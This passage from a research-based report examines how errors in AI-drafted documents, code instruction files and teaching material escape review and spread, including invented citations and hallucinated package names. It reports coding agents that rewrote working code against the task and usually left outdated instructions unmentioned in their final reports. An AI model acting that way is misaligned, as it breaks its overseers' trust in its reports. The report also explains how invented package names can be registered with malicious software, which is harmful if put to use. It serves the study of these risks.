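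People also differ in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. These are the doctors' own estimates, so a doctor who overlooks errors would report few of them.

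### Experiments on people checking AI output

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it produces two kinds of error: acting on wrong advice from the machine (an error of commission) and overlooking a problem because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission). A reviewer who accepts the 36-month interval makes an error of commission. If the draft left out a safety step and the reviewer did not notice, that would be an error of omission.

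Reviewers can miss errors even when they have professional knowledge of the subject. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. Only one doctor dealt with all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In many other cases, then, they edited the draft but left the error in.

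Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists were judging images, so the exact figures may not carry over to documents.

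Irons and colleagues tested whether people check answers better when they are given help. They divided 162 members of the public into three equal groups and told everyone that an AI had produced the answers. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
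|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Correct judgements include right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while acceptances include right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. The difference between them therefore depends only on the wrong answers:

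share caught = 0.5 + (correct judgements − acceptances) / 0.6

About 30% of the answers were wrong. People given the AI explanation missed about 60% of these wrong answers, compared with 26% for those given the full article. Overall accuracy shows little of this gap, because people who accept nearly every answer also accept nearly all the right ones. The differences in catching wrong answers were statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy were not.

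Other AI checkers may not make people worse at checking. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants it would assess whether the answer was correct. A model prompted to look for errors might have helped. The participants also had less at stake than professionals. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation, so short extracts may also be inadequate for complex claims.

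The same people had a general warning, since they knew they were judging answers written by an AI. More specific guidance may help reviewers find more errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to assess AI answers about papers the scientists had written. They readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. A list of 20 error patterns then appeared to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. This was an interview study, so it does not measure how many more errors reviewers would catch with the list.

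*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to make their own decision before seeing it. For example, someone reviewing a manual could look up the test interval before reading the draft. According to the paper, explanations can also help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

None of these experiments compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. The most obvious effect of a deadline is that reviewers check fewer claims. If a reviewer checks a random 8% of the claims, as in the five-minute case, and catches 74% of the errors among them, about 94% of all errors pass review. In the relief-valve example's model of spread, raising the pass rate from 40% to 94% raises the reproduction number from 0.72 to 1.69. Even at 45.8 seconds per claim, 61% of errors pass and the reproduction number is 1.1. The pass rates that Zhao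 and colleagues estimated for invented citations, 79% at arXiv and 85% at journals, fall between 61% and 94%.

Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look out of place, and a doctor who was at the consultation knows what was said. *For the record* warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

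### Three official documents

Three public bodies published documents with invented or faulty sources in 2025 and 2026. In each case, someone outside the organisation noticed first.

The EU agency ENISA issued two such reports in October and November 2025. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Researchers at a German university became suspicious when passages seemed inconclusive and links did not work. One faulty link to a Microsoft page contained the name APT29, though Microsoft calls that Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions.

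Almost anyone at ENISA could have caught the dead links. Opening all 492 at 30 seconds each would take about four hours, and a program could do it in minutes. A dead link doesn't prove that a source was invented, because websites move their pages, but reviewers can use it to decide which sources to check. The agency also had a suitable method, published in August, under which its analysts score the quality of their sources (ENISA, 2025). *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the October report (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), thanks several networks of outside experts for their feedback and validation. Experts asked to judge an account of cyber threats may well assume that somebody else has opened the links.

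Readers of the earlier version of the October report could not trace the claims with faulty footnotes to their evidence. The faulty footnotes do not show that ENISA's conclusions were wrong, and the report's change log lists only "References edited", in December 2025 and January 2026.

More senior people approved South Africa's draft national AI policy. Cabinet did so on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published the draft for comment on 10 April, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). The news outlet News24 then found that several journals cited in the draft were fictitious, ITWeb (2026) reported. At least six of the 67 sources (9%) were probably invented by AI. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal that month. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated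 sources* (2026) quotes his explanation that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification".

Cabinet ministers could hardly have been expected to look up journal articles, but the drafters and their quality checkers could have searched for all 67 titles in a little over two hours, at two minutes each. The policy's main proposals included an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator. Invented sources remove some of the stated support for these proposals but cannot make them false, because they are choices about what the government should do. Tech Newsday expected most of them to survive in the corrected version (*South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered*, 2026).

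The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that on 1 July 2025, three days before the final version, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of broken links under the heading of formatting issues. Three links led to missing pages, and others had stray spaces in the address.

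Checking those three links would not have exposed the invented sources, because the linked documents existed, as DEWR later confirmed. The invented source the report cited most often was a book on welfare law attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. Six footnotes cited it, each with page numbers but no link. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm in August. A specialist could doubt the book on sight, and anyone else could have searched the publisher's catalogue.

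Deloitte replied on 22 August that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, a journalist pointed out that the report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a Federal Court order that has no such paragraphs. The invented quotation misinformed readers about the law as well as about the report's sources.

DEWR then checked the references one by one, but even then it was inconsistent. Five footnotes cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The checkers questioned the number in three of them and marked the other two "Accurate".

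According to a letter in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, a second release of emails, Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case. DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

Deloitte says, based on a review directed by its own chief risk officer, that its corrections changed none of the findings or recommendations. In August, it had proposed replacing all six citations of the invented book with the same chapter from a real one. If replacing a source changes none of the conclusions, they probably never depended on that source. The footnotes are no evidence for the conclusions, which may still be correct because much of Deloitte's original review examined computer code and internal records.

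### Errors in documents written by people

People make mistakes in technical documents too. Medical papers often misrepresented the works they cited well before ChatGPT, and peer review does not remove every error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a program that searches published AI research papers for objective mistakes such as invalid proofs and incorrect formulas. A company deciding whether to draft with AI should therefore compare the results with what its staff would have written.

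Few studies directly compare AI drafts with human ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy, but twenty replies are too few to rule out a large one, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models overgeneralised more often than people did when summarising research.

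Two drafts with the same error rate can have different error rates after review. In the example of 100 claims, both drafts began with ten errors, but the reviewer who checked only awkward sentences left five in the human draft and nine in the AI draft.

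## What wrong documentation does to developers and coding agents

The harm from an error that passes review depends on what readers do with the document. Software documentation is useful for studying this because researchers can compare it with the code it describes and record what programmers and AI models do after reading it. This documentation ranges from short code comments to the README, which tells newcomers how to install and use a project.

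Developers also write documentation for coding agents, which use a language model to read and edit a project's files and run commands. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex start each session by loading an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that describes the project and how to work on it. An error in this file therefore reaches the agent in every session, whereas a person may read a README only once.

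### Measuring the quality of documentation

Suppose a README says that a project's tests are in `tests/valves` and that all new tests belong there. Researchers can judge the README on four qualities.

| Quality | Meaning in the example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The folder exists and contains the tests | Check each claim and count the false ones |
| Completeness | The README also mentions any setup the tests need | Compare it with a reference text, or see whether readers can predict what the code does |
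| Currency | Somebody corrects the line when the tests move | Replay the project's history and count the claims that later changes made false |
| Consistency with the code | Developers do put new tests there | Turn each rule into an automatic check and run it on the code |

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked whether the agent instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects were accurate, up to date and consistent. Their program could not find about 5% of the 41,090 folders and files mentioned in them. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of the mentions were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. More than half of the program's flags were false alarms, as in the citation audits.

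Developers also kept these files fairly current. When code moved, they eventually corrected 61% of the mentions that became false, usually in the same set of changes as the move.

Consistency was worse. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. Such a rule may accurately describe the design a team wants, but it will mislead a newcomer who reads it as a description of the existing code.

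Estimates of how often people revise instruction files vary with the projects studied. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first version. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular public projects in which developers had edited four in five sets of instructions. Popular projects have more people to notice a wrong line, but they can still be slow to correct it. According to Xu and Wu, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex project contained an instruction for 24 days that directed agents to update a document somebody had already deleted.

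### How good AI-written documentation is

In *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025) had a professional technical writer score 72 AI-written texts about a Nokia product for programming mobile networks. Three models wrote the texts, some of them short answers and others whole documentation pages, using passages retrieved from the product's official documentation. A perfect text scored 1. The writer deducted 0.25 for an error that caused no serious confusion, 0.5 for a significantly misleading one, and 0.75 for one that could damage the company's image, such as a missing privacy reminder. The score therefore measures more than accuracy, since a text lost more points for a missing reminder than for a misleading statement.

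GPT-4 averaged above 0.75, GPT-3.5 above 0.5, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, below 0.5. All three models are now obsolete, and only one writer did the scoring. The more lasting result is that GPT-4's automated scores of the same texts, including its own, had only a weak to moderate association with the writer's (0.27, where 1 would be the strongest possible).

One disagreement shows why completeness is hard to score. A user asked for example code that attaches a device to a "slice", a reserved part of a network. The writer gave GPT-4's answer full marks, but the AI judge gave it 0.25 because the answer omitted the requirement that the slice already be active. The writer thought that reminder belonged elsewhere in the documentation. The judge also misapplied its scale. A score of 0.25 means "major errors", but the judge's comment described the answer as relevant and correct.

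AI-written documentation can be better than the human version. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents Documentary, a system that tries to describe code accurately and completely. A model predicted the output of functions 12.8% to 24.5% more accurately with Documentary's descriptions than with human-written documentation or descriptions from another automatic method. Developers also rated Documentary's descriptions more useful than the original documentation for understanding and editing code. Because the other automatic method did worse, the result is stronger evidence about Documentary than about AI drafting in general.

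How much AI-written documentation helps developers may depend on how much they already know. In a controlled experiment reported in *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024), it helped inexperienced developers understand code, but its effect on professionals was mixed.

Project guides for agents often get less care. Claude Code, Codex and similar tools have a command that reads a project and drafts an instruction file for it. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists a common fault called "init fossilization", in which nobody reviews or updates the draft, so it becomes the permanent guide.

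### Wrong comments and missing comments

Few researchers have traced a bug back to a wrong comment. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) describes a study by Tan and colleagues, whose program compared comments with code in four large projects, including Linux and Mozilla. They found two outdated Mozilla comments that had caused new bugs in later versions. Some developers also acknowledged that other mismatches could mislead people and cause bugs. These cases show that outdated comments can cause bugs, but not how often they do. Counting bugs near outdated comments would not show this either, because hurried developers may neglect both the comments and the code.

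Experiments are easier to run on models. In an early one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote tests for 164 short Python functions. Each test pairs an input with the output the model predicts, so misinterpreting the function leads to failing tests. Without comments, 44.7% of GPT-3.5's tests and 78.5% of GPT-4's passed. With a comment taken from a different function, the figures fell to 22.1% and 68.1%. Adding correct comments made no significant difference. A comment from a different function is more wrong than most outdated comments, so the drop doesn't show how much a typical outdated comment would lower the pass rate.

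*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) also found that models lose little when documentation is missing. It tested seven models on programming tasks with and without docstrings, the descriptions that developers attach to code. Docstrings improved results by an average of 1.25%. Only two models showed a statistically significant benefit, and it was negligible in size.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of coding agents by Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) in which wrong guidance did more harm than missing guidance. The agents chose the better implementation every time when a written standard agreed with the existing code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard prescribed a worse practice. Missing guidance also hurt results here, unlike in the docstring experiment, perhaps because agents can often work out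 what code does even when they can't tell which of two practices a team prefers.

### What instruction files do to agents

An instruction file can cost money even if every line is true. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less well-known ones. Each agent worked without an instruction file and then with one that an AI model had drafted. The less well-known projects also had files supplied by their own developers.

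| Instruction file | Tasks | Average change in success | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 300, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-written | 138, smaller projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-provided | 138, smaller projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant, so the AI-written files probably made little difference. The developers' files led to significantly better results than the AI-written ones on the same tasks.

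The agents did more work because they followed the files. For example, they used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more files. Most of the AI-written files included an overview of the project's folders, but agents with these overviews did not reach the relevant code sooner.

The experiment measured the effect of having a file but did not test the effect of errors in it. The cost finding may not hold everywhere. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a 124-task study by Lulla and colleagues in which an agent typically finished sooner and wrote less text when it had an AGENTS.md file.

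To test the effect of wrong instruction files, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might require `print` for reporting messages while every module used `logging`. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices between the two conventions. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

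Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive information. The agent's software presents the file as instructions, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over such output so that a malicious web page cannot take control of an agent. An outdated line in the file gets the same priority. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and stopped rewriting it. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the agents might obey any explicit rule for settling conflicts.

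The added sentence could also cause errors that this experiment was not designed to find. In all 40 projects, the file was out of date and the code was right. But a team replacing an old library may write "do not use the old library" while most of its code still uses it. An agent told to follow existing code might then keep using the old library. Ghimire and Damian's 33 broken rules suggest that such conflicts are not rare.

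Outdated paths and commands did less damage. Mehtiyev and colleagues found three real instructions that had become wrong when developers moved code: a command for running tests, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. Across 732 runs, two Claude models then tried to fix bugs with the outdated instruction, a corrected one, or none. They fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

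The agents used an outdated line only when it was relevant to their task. They used the wrong test command in 78 of 80 runs and the wrong procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the wrong file location, because no task required that file.

The test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The failure was easy to miss because the agents had passed the command's output through another program to shorten it, and that program reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the repair tested nothing. Sonnet averaged 7.8 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, with the outdated line and 5.8 with the corrected one, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Sonnet also averaged 7.8 actions with no line, so in this case wrong guidance was no worse than missing guidance.

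The agents almost always found the right tests or folder in the end, but none corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the error remained for the next session. They used an outdated line in 133 runs and mentioned the problem in only 21 of their final reports. They didn't disobey, since their task was to fix a bug, but a developer who sees only a successful repair has no reason to check the file.

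### From an invented package name to copied commands

Programmers install many libraries as packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent the names of packages they recommend. If an invented name ends up in a README or an agent's instructions, other people may run a command to install a package that the model made up.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues had run on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original experiment, 5.2% of the software packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%, including for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2.

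Smaller models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One small Qwen model invented almost half of the packages it named.

Counting these names is as error-prone as counting fabricated citations. The 24.7% rate excludes modules that come with Python, and including them would raise it to 32.3%. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as invented. The fourth version, released in November, replaced those figures after a check against the live registries.

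Models often repeat an invented package name. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The model repeated the name all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Churilov also found 104 names that all five models had invented, although the models came from four companies.

Unlike a repeated misprint, a repeated package name is weak evidence of copying, because two developers can easily get the same name from a model without seeing each other's work. For the same reason, asking a second model whether a package exists is not an independent check.

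The best-known case involves `huggingface-cli`, a real program for working with Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The program comes in a package with a different name, but models' answers repeatedly included an instruction to install a package called `huggingface-cli`. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, published a harmless package under that name to see whether anyone would install it. In 2024 The Register reported that the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, contained the wrong command, according to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

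Reports differ on the number and cause of the package's downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and says nobody knows whether they resulted from AI-written code, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes. It also says Alibaba's project later removed the command. SecurityWeek reports more than 30,000 downloads and attributes them to AI recommendations. The more cautious account is better supported, because a developer could have confused the tool's name with the package's name without a model's help.

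Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the package name `react-codeshift` to one set of changes that a developer published on 17 October 2025. The changes added 47 AI-written "skill" files, which contain instructions for coding agents on particular jobs. At least two included commands to run `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. Its name combines those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, much as many invented citations combine pieces of real papers.

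By mid-January 2026, the name was in 237 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. None was a major project. About 100 were forks, copies of an entire project that anyone can make with a click. One user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. In the simple model of spread, the chance of passing review is close to 100% for a fork, because the person copying the project doesn't have to read the sentence.

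Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, published a harmless package under the name before anyone else could. It was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automatic scanners fetch it, and 12 more times over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, since an unused package usually gets none after the first day. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what made the requests.

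In both cases, the command may later start working because somebody has published harmful software under the invented name, and a reader who follows the instructions will then install it. This is uncommon so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malicious software. Researchers like Lanyado and Eriksen may have registered others as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malicious.

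### Errors that a test run or an AI model can catch

Some errors in software documentation show up as soon as someone runs the example. A command to install an invented package fails as long as nobody has registered the name, and a command that points to a missing folder returns an error. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents that used an outdated line typically found the right place two actions later. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) applies the same kind of check to ordinary comments by having a model turn each one into tests that can be run.

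AI can also shorten the work of keeping documentation current. For a master's thesis, *AI-Assisted Automation for Maintaining User Documentation*, Lassila (2026) built a tool for a company's user manuals. A maintainer describes a change to the software, and a model searches the manuals for passages that the change makes wrong. The model must quote the old passage exactly and propose a replacement, or report that no update is needed. The maintainer must approve any replacement before it goes into the manual.

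The maintainer made eight real updates by hand and then repeated them with the tool. For the seven updates the tool could handle, the total time fell by 48%, from 65 minutes to 34. Most of the time saved was in finding the right document and passage. The tool's suggestion was correct in five of the eight cases, partly correct in one and wrong in two.

The 48% time saving is probably too high. It leaves out the eighth update, which the tool could not do and which took 18 minutes by hand. Counting those 18 minutes both with and without the tool lowers the saving to 37%, even before adding the time lost on the tool's failed attempt. The maintainer had also just made each update by hand, so checking the tool's suggestion would have been quicker than usual.

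The eighth update was the only one that described an entirely new feature. The manuals contained no outdated passage for the tool to find, so it proposed changes to unrelated text, which the maintainer rejected.

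## Errors in courses and textbooks, and what learners keep

A programmer who runs a command that points to a missing folder usually sees an error message, but an apprentice who is wrongly taught that a relief valve needs a test every 36 months gets no such warning and may earn a mark for repeating the error.

Suppose the training firm in the relief-valve example puts the wrong interval, 36 months instead of 12, on a slide and in the final exam's answer key. The apprentices take the course because they don't know the standard, so they can't judge the slide as an experienced engineer could. Even an apprentice who has read the standard loses a mark for answering 12. Afterwards the apprentices go to different companies, where some will write schedules, manuals or courses of their own. If 200 people take the course and one in a hundred later puts the interval in a document, the slide leads to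 two attempted copies, the same number assumed for the manual. The firm can correct the slide for next year's class, but people who have already left won't see the correction.

### Audits of AI-written teaching material

The teacher is the first person who could catch an error. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher described using AI to generate a twelve-question paper in which only three or four questions matched the textbook. Another warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a teacher who doesn't know the subject well would pass it on. Most of the failures these teachers reported were mismatches with the curriculum. With the textbook open, these are easier to spot than false statements about the subject.

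Some errors appear only when somebody works through the material. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI-written lesson on a framework for making choices. In its worked example, about where to buy a drink, the shop had to be within ten minutes' walk and all four candidates were described as qualifying, but the example misapplied the framework the lesson was meant to teach. The educator caught this in review, and also had the narration changed to explain that the framework was devised for the course and was not an established one.

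*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Powell and Courchesne found factual errors and fabricated resources in ChatGPT's science plans for first-grade classes. There are more audits of AI-written teaching material in medicine than in schools. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, experts compared AI-written and human-written questions for an emergency medicine exam. University of Wollongong researchers examined the feedback that a chatbot called SmartTest gave to law students. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on a statistics exam. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked each message from Google's LearnLM before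 a pupil saw it.

| Material | Who judged it | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine questions, AI-written | Expert reviewers | 6% of questions |
| Emergency medicine questions, human-written | Expert reviewers | 4% of questions |
| Feedback on a statistics exam | Two of the study's authors | 7% of comments |
| Law chatbot, problem scenarios | The researchers | 40–54% of conversations |
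| Law chatbot, short-answer questions | The researchers | 6–27% of conversations |
| LearnLM's draft messages to pupils | The supervising tutors | 0.1% of messages |

The law figures look worst partly because they count whole conversations, which have more chances to contain an error than single messages. The LearnLM figure, 5 of 3,617 messages, covers only the errors that tutors flagged. Checkers miss some errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the mistakes planted in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos.

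Only the medical exam row includes a comparison with human-written questions, and the gap in factual errors is small. The gap is larger for other faults. Reviewers judged 14% of the AI-written questions to be at the wrong level of difficulty, against 1% of the human-written ones, and found twice as many duplicates in the AI-written set.

Other medical studies describe more serious errors. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of AI-written clinical cases, reports that experts often judged the cases accurate but frequently found missing or contradictory information, including wrong diagnoses and drug errors. In one study it covers, 80% of items met the criteria for medical accuracy. In *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)*, a study of teaching material for trainee anaesthetists, most responses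 were accurate, but some of the inaccurate ones could have harmed a patient if a trainee had acted on them. *Chatgpt vs traditional pedagogy* reports that ChatGPT wrongly described the images it made for a urology teacher's lecture as scientifically accurate.

Comparable audits of AI-written safety or cybersecurity courses are scarce, so their error rates are largely unknown.

Exam preparation carries a particular risk because the same AI model can write both the question and the answer. *Artificial Professionalism* tested six models on an exam that helps select British doctors for specialist training, and reports that the question banks candidates use increasingly contain AI-written questions. A candidate who disagrees with a wrong answer in the question bank will usually assume the mistake is their own.

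Students' complaints are a poor substitute for an audit because students can miss errors or dispute correct answers. In *Next-Gen Education* (2025), over 35% of students on two computing courses said they had never found incorrect information in the AI-written lessons, which could mean that the lessons were accurate or that the students missed the errors. In *StudentBench* (2026), students disputed about 11% of one small model's answers to quantitative practice problems, but nobody verified whether those answers were wrong.

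### Obvious and convincing errors in exam feedback

Herklotz and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on each answer that 70 students at the University of Munich gave in a mock exam of 38 exercises. The model had the lecturers' correct answers, an advantage most drafting models lack. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a second checked those the first had marked as wrong. They counted as an error anything that might mislead a first-term student, a broad definition, and found errors in 167 comments, or between two and three per student.

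The errors mostly affected the students who needed help. Errors appeared in 11% of the comments on wrong answers and under 3% of those on right answers.

Students can easily recognise some of these errors. In ten cases, a student correctly wrote that holiday spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 marked this wrong on the grounds that the answer was "30 cents". Elsewhere it used an English word in a German sentence, or added birds and fish to a table about dogs and cats. Such errors waste time and are frustrating, but a student who is sure of the answer can dismiss them.

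Other errors were explanations that sounded convincing but were wrong. Eight comments confused ordinal variables, which have a natural order, such as school grades, with nominal variables, which have none, such as eye colour. In another 14, the model displayed one valid formula for the chi-squared test and then explained the steps of a different one. A beginner can't easily tell that the explanation doesn't match the formula.

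Herklotz and colleagues expect convincing errors to do more lasting harm than obvious ones, because a student who notices an error may learn from working out what is wrong. They did not test this or record which errors the students noticed. In a later survey, 93% of the respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback useful. The 7% rate is out of date because the version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, but the distinction between convincing and obvious errors applies to any model that still makes mistakes.

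### A textbook with references to works that do not exist

In April 2025 Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, released an introductory ebook called *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*. A researcher learned from a Google Scholar alert that the book cited them, but found their name on works that did not exist, and tipped off Retraction Watch. Its journalists checked 18 of the book's 46 citations and found that two-thirds of those either did not exist or had substantial errors (*Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations*, 2025).

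Even if the other 28 were perfect, about a quarter of the book's references would be faulty. The citation audits found the same kinds of errors. One reference listed a real preprint as an article in a magazine that had never published it. Another cited a section of the well-known textbook *Deep Learning* that one of the textbook's authors said "doesn't seem to exist".

The book's author, Govindakumar Madhavan, did not say whether a language model had written any of it. Springer Nature requires authors to declare AI use beyond basic copy editing, and the book contained no declaration. The references suggest AI use but can't prove it. They also don't show whether the book explained machine learning correctly, which would matter more to a student.

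Springer Nature decided to retract the book two weeks after the first article. Retraction Watch reported that readers had accessed it 3,782 times by 26 June. The publisher removed the book's web page and said that a version clearly marked as retracted would replace it. Until then, links to the book led to a "Page not found" message with no explanation. Yung En Chee, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, asked the university's library on 2 July to suspend access, and the book was no longer in its catalogue by 14 July. Other libraries would have depended on someone equally alert. A reader who had already downloaded a chapter would learn of the retraction only by looking for it.

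### What learners notice

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of whether learners catch errors. It used a chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors while teaching introductory statistics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the web. They could also report a problem with a button under every reply, and they received a small bonus for using it.

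Participants learning statistics from a chatbot that made errors had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to the university's press release, Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. Scores dropped more among people who knew less about statistics beforehand, and people who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew, which fails on a new topic.

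The drop in scores is probably larger than ordinary AI teaching material would cause, because the researchers aimed each error at what the learners were practising. The comparison was also quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the drop. Some learners may also have noticed errors without reporting them.

In a second experiment, reported in *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All the learners solved twelve maths problems, but each group received different feedback. Each learner answered the same questions before and after solving the problems.

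| Feedback | Significant gain from first test to second | Significantly larger gain than with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Yes |
| Half containing errors | No | No |
| All containing errors | Yes | Yes |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the task than learners who got no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and learned by working out the answers themselves. If so, feedback that is wrong half the time may be worse than feedback that is always wrong, because it gives learners less reason to suspect it. But each group had only about 63 people, and a gain that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the learners gained nothing.

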